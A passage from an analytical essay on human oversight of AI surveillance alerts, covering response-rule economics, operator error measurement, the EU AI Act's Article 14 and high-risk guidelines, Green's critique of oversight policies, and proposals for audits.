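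A simple comparison shows when such a rule is worthwhile. Always responding is better if

loss from a missed event / cost of a needless response > false alerts the operator would have stopped / true alerts the operator would have stopped

Suppose one bag in a million contains a bomb hidden in a laptop, and screeners perform as they did with laptops left inside bags. In a million bags, they would correctly dismiss about 83,000 false alarms and wrongly dismiss an average of 0.4 true ones, or roughly 200,000 correct dismissals for each missed bomb. If a search costs $3, the rule of searching every bag that sets off an alarm is worth its cost when a missed bomb would do more than about $600,000 of harm, and a bomb on an aircraft would do far more than that.

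In the camera example, the operator stops 950 false alerts and 0.095 true ones, or 10,000 false alerts for every true one. If sending armed officers to confront someone over a false alert costs about $5,700, including the risk of a wrongful shooting, a fixed rule of sending them to every alert would be worthwhile only if a missed incident did more than $57 million of harm that they would have prevented. Some attacks might do that much harm, but officers would have to respond to an alert every minute, and innocent people would bear most of the harm from these responses.

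A rule requiring a stop after every face recognition alert would have prevented officers in the London trials from rejecting even the 16 alerts that they did.

A better approach is to make the harmless steps mandatory and leave those that could cause harm to human judgement. For example, a rule could require operators to open a second camera view for every gun alert, but someone would have to confirm what the image shows before sending armed police. Rules can also restrain people, for instance by removing a cancelled alert from every recipient's screen and blocking a dispatch unless someone supplies new evidence.

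### What a control room would have to log

A control room cannot tell whether any of these measures works just by recording how many alerts there were and when someone acknowledged each one.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Detector version, score and threshold | Whether the detector changed as well as the operator's behaviour |
| Images opened, and for how long | Whether the operator checked the alert or dismissed it unseen |
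| Judgement before and after seeing an outline or score | Whether the extra information corrected or misled the operator |
| Decision, response time and alerts waiting | Whether the operator was overloaded |
| Result at the scene or from a later review | Whether the alert was true and needed action |
| Test events, and samples of video without alerts | How often the software and the operator miss something |

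Reviewers should also judge a sample of dismissed alerts without knowing what the operator decided. Otherwise, a wrongly dismissed alert will appear in the log as a false alarm.

The service then has to look at true and false alerts together. Suppose operators accept 70% of true alerts and 0.8% of false ones before training, and 90% and 5% afterwards. They catch more incidents, but their d′ is still about 2.9, so they have become more willing to accept alerts, not better at distinguishing true ones from false ones. If they instead accepted 90% of true alerts and still only 0.8% of false ones after training, d′ would rise to about 3.7.

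The service could randomly assign shifts to work with or without the measure, so that the two groups are comparable. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of true alerts that operators accept, each group would need about 290 true alerts. At ten test alerts per shift, that means 29 shifts per group, or more if operators differ widely. Using only real incidents, a control room would need about seven months of continuous operation with the measure and another seven without it.

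## What the law requires of human oversight

A control room can choose whether to adopt these measures, but the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, will require some services to make human oversight work. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseers must be able to do. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 requires the service using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

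### What an overseer must be able to do

None of the people in the right-hand column worked under Article 14, but their experience suggests how hard each requirement may be to meet.

| Ability listed in Article 14 | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | French services rarely counted misses, so operators could not know how many events the software missed |
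| Remain aware of automation bias | Students who knew a flight computer could be wrong still followed 65% of its wrong instructions |
| Interpret the output correctly | Staff could have mistaken the alleged 90% score at Kenwood High School for the chance that a gun was present |
| Disregard or override the output | Street officers in London often overruled control room decisions not to stop someone |
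| Interrupt the system | French operators had to ask an administrator to pause detection on a single camera |

Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. This is a weak requirement, since awareness did not stop the students from relying too much on automation. The article also sets no minimum for the share of false alerts that reviewers must reject.

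Article 14 still demands more than the EU's older data protection rule, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A service could claim to meet that rule by having someone approve every alert. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 may protect people better because it requires oversight to be effective, but acknowledges that it is hard to specify when oversight is effective enough. London's officers rejected at most 53% of false face matches, and the Act doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

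### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people at a distance without their active involvement. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital behind this rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system.

In the earlier example of two people with independent errors, requiring both to agree cut the share of false matches accepted from 25% to 6%. If each person accepts 90% of true matches, however, the two together would accept only 81%. If the second person knows that the first has accepted a match, and therefore accepts 60% of the false ones that reach them, 15% of false matches get through. The benefit of requiring two people thus depends heavily on whether they check each match "separately".

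EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-check rule where they consider it disproportionate. So the authorities with the most power over a wrongly matched person may need only one check. One practical argument for the exemption is that a wanted person can disappear while a second officer studies the picture. But in London the time pressure came partly from how close to the camera the police had chosen to stand. Standing further away would have given both reviewers more time.

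### Which alerts count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify systems by their intended purpose. A supplier cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to check its output. The Commission also gives examples in *Law Enforcement* and *Biometrics*, two pages of its online guide to the Act.

| What the system does | Status in the Commission's draft |
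|---|---|
| Matches passers-by to a watchlist | High-risk, where the law permits it at all |
| Detects weapons, suspicious parcels or gunshots | Generally not high-risk |
| Detects people on railway tracks without identifying them | Not high-risk |
| Detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance | Generally not high-risk |
| Judges from voices, faces and movements that a concert crowd is becoming aggressive | High-risk, as emotion recognition |
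| Predicts overcrowding or a stampede | Outside the category for predicting who will be a victim of crime |
| Decides when or where to send emergency services | High-risk |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. Software that detects a fighting stance is generally not high-risk, but a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" from gait, movement and facial analysis is high-risk because the Commission thinks it infers anger. Operators could receive almost the same alert from either system and would find it equally hard to check.

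The classification also depends more on what a system analyses than on what happens to people afterwards. The Commission leaves gunshot detectors out of the law enforcement category because they detect sounds, not people. Yet Chicago police patted down at least one person after each of 825 gunshot alerts. A gun detector like the one at Kenwood High School would probably fall outside Article 14 too, unless its purpose included deciding where to send the police.

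That exception could also affect crowd alerts. The Commission treats a wildfire system as high-risk if it clearly recommends how to allocate staff, even though people make the final decision. By the same reasoning, a system that warns that a station entrance is dangerously full would probably not be high-risk, but one that recommends sending 20 officers there might be. Article 14 would then not apply to most anonymous crowd warnings, although they are the hardest alerts to verify. Other laws may still apply to them, as the French law on algorithmic video does.

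The draft could change. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to predict that a particular person will commit a crime when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. Software that flagged a man at a station as a likely thief because of his age and travel habits would probably break this rule. The ban would not cover a forecast of more thefts at the station that evening, because it concerns a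 place, or an alert that someone has just reached into another passenger's bag, because it reports something that has already happened.

An officer's review does not make a banned prediction lawful, because the assessment must also be based on objective facts linked to a crime. In one of the Commission's examples, police looking for a missing child use software to assess registered sex offenders nearby, based on their past offences and movements. The Commission considers this high-risk but not banned, because the software uses verifiable facts as well as profiling.

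Article 5 also bars police from using live face recognition in public, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A watchlist of everyone wanted by the police would be too broad.

### When the rules apply, and what Britain plans

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, with a grace period for some existing systems.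 Camera services therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

Britain is still working out its own rules. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran until February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, the government said in May that the forthcoming Police Reform Bill would contain a framework for face recognition. At the time of the consultation, the Home Office had not decided whether the framework should also cover software that infers things about people without identifying them.

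JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the Home Office's proposed legal framework to cover any policing tool that monitors or infers information about individuals or groups. That would include much of the crowd analysis that the EU's high-risk rules leave out. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against copying the EU's AI Act, whose safeguards the civil liberties group considers vague and easy to get around. The Act's two-person rule partly supports this criticism, since national law can remove it for the police.

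### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. This makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for suppliers and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

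For example, suppose a city council would accept at most two wrongful stops for every 30 false face matches, and approves a system because officers will check every alert. If those officers performed as London's may have, they would wrongly stop 14 people for every 30 false matches, seven times the council's limit. Their checks would prevent some wrongful stops, but the council would have approved a system it should have rejected.

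Green's claim that people cannot provide the oversight is too sweeping for surveillance alerts. Operators can usually tell whether someone has crossed a line, and RATP's staff dismissed hundreds of false alerts during the Olympics. The claim is much stronger for face matches and warnings of future crowd danger, where operators may not be able to see the mistake.

### Biased advice and human overseers

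The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers and played a game in which they could repay money entrusted to them. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among other information, while a "fair" version left those two out.

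The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic AI. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI's advice might lead them to discriminate.

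| Advice | Pattern in the professionals' choices |
|---|---|
| None | Favoured women and Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference by gender, but still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men and Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. But even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. People can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, so a high rejection rate does not prove that oversight works.

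The professionals' pay may explain why the warning about discrimination had so little effect. They were paid more for choosing good performers but nothing extra for being fair. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The generic AI was also more accurate in training, at 92% versus 85% for the fair version in the banking task. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether decisions had been right.

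Choosing between job applicants is quite different from checking an alert, but discrimination may be even harder for a camera operator to notice because it often appears only across many decisions. An officer who checks one face match at a time cannot see that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in a year were Black. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest monitoring outcomes and reviewing decisions to override the AI. Someone other than the individual overseer would have to do this.

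### Replies to Green

One reply is to test oversight before relying on it. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) proposes using human overseers only where they have proved effective for the task. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* notes that oversight sometimes works, as when British child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

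A test need not be very large. Suppose a service wants evidence that its reviewers reject at least 90% of false alerts. Rejecting all of 29 realistic false alerts would be fairly good evidence, because reviewers with a true rate below 90% would do so less than 5% of the time. The test must also include true alerts, or someone who rejected everything would pass. The service would also have to repeat the test, since operators' habits change with experience.

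Green proposes making the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly treats human oversight as one layer of a larger safety system, often shared among several people and organisations. This suits surveillance because the person checking an alert usually cannot change the threshold, the number of cameras or how many colleagues are on duty.

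A third reply is that removing the human could be worse. This is true of many alerts, since even an imperfect operator can stop most of the false ones. Green can accept this, because a human check may be worth having and still be too weak to justify approving the system. I think Green is right that a government should not count the check as a safeguard until someone has measured how well it works.

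### Who is responsible for an approved false alert?

When an operator approves a false gun alert and police handcuff a teenager, the operator has made the last decision before the dispatch. But the supplier designed the detector, and the service set the threshold and decided how many alerts each person would handle. The AI Act gives both organisations duties, but meeting those duties would not settle who was at fault in a particular case.

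Blaming the operator is fair if the picture clearly showed an umbrella and the operator had time to look but did not, and much less fair if the operator had no time. If the overloaded officer at the Cannes film festival had approved a false alert, the managers who arranged the work would have deserved much of the blame. A supplier that knew umbrellas often fooled the detector and did not tell the service would share the blame.

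*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran British post offices. The system did not use AI, but people trusted it despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. A researcher who studied the case called it a "gross failure of management". The brief concludes that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error, and that training, design and an organisation's policies all affect how much people defer to a machine.

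Records can also omit the software's part in a mistake. SNCF's offence reports named the operator but not the algorithm, so someone accused of trespassing might never learn that software had prompted the check. If the report mentioned the alert, the accused could ask how often that detector was wrong, and it would help a court decide whether the operator had judged independently.

### Outside audits of AI cameras

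Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, proposes an independent check on the organisations that run AI cameras. Before any AI output could leave its system, a city would have to declare which cameras it had used, for what period and why (Zorz, 2026, *Who watches the AI watching your street?*). An outside body called the Recorder would compare the declaration with the legal rules and log its decision in a record that is hard to alter. The Recorder could not see the output itself.

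The city could still falsely claim to be looking for a missing child and use the output for something else. Unannounced audits would therefore compare some declarations with what the city had released, and those responsible for a false declaration could face penalties. Fujii's principle is that the expected penalty should exceed the benefit of misuse. If misuse is worth $1,000 and auditors examine 1% of releases, the penalty must be more than $100,000, assuming that they recognise every case of misuse they examine.

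The proposal has gaps, some of which Fujii acknowledges. An organisation that bypassed the system would leave no record, and the Recorder could become too close to the organisations it oversees. It would also enforce discriminatory rules just as it enforces fair ones.

More importantly for operators, these audits would check for misuse but not for mistakes. A city could declare its purpose truthfully and still send police in response to hundreds of false alerts. To find mistakes, auditors would need to judge a sample of accepted and dismissed alerts themselves and watch some video that produced no alert. They would also need the power to take those samples, because some French services did not check for missed incidents even when asked.
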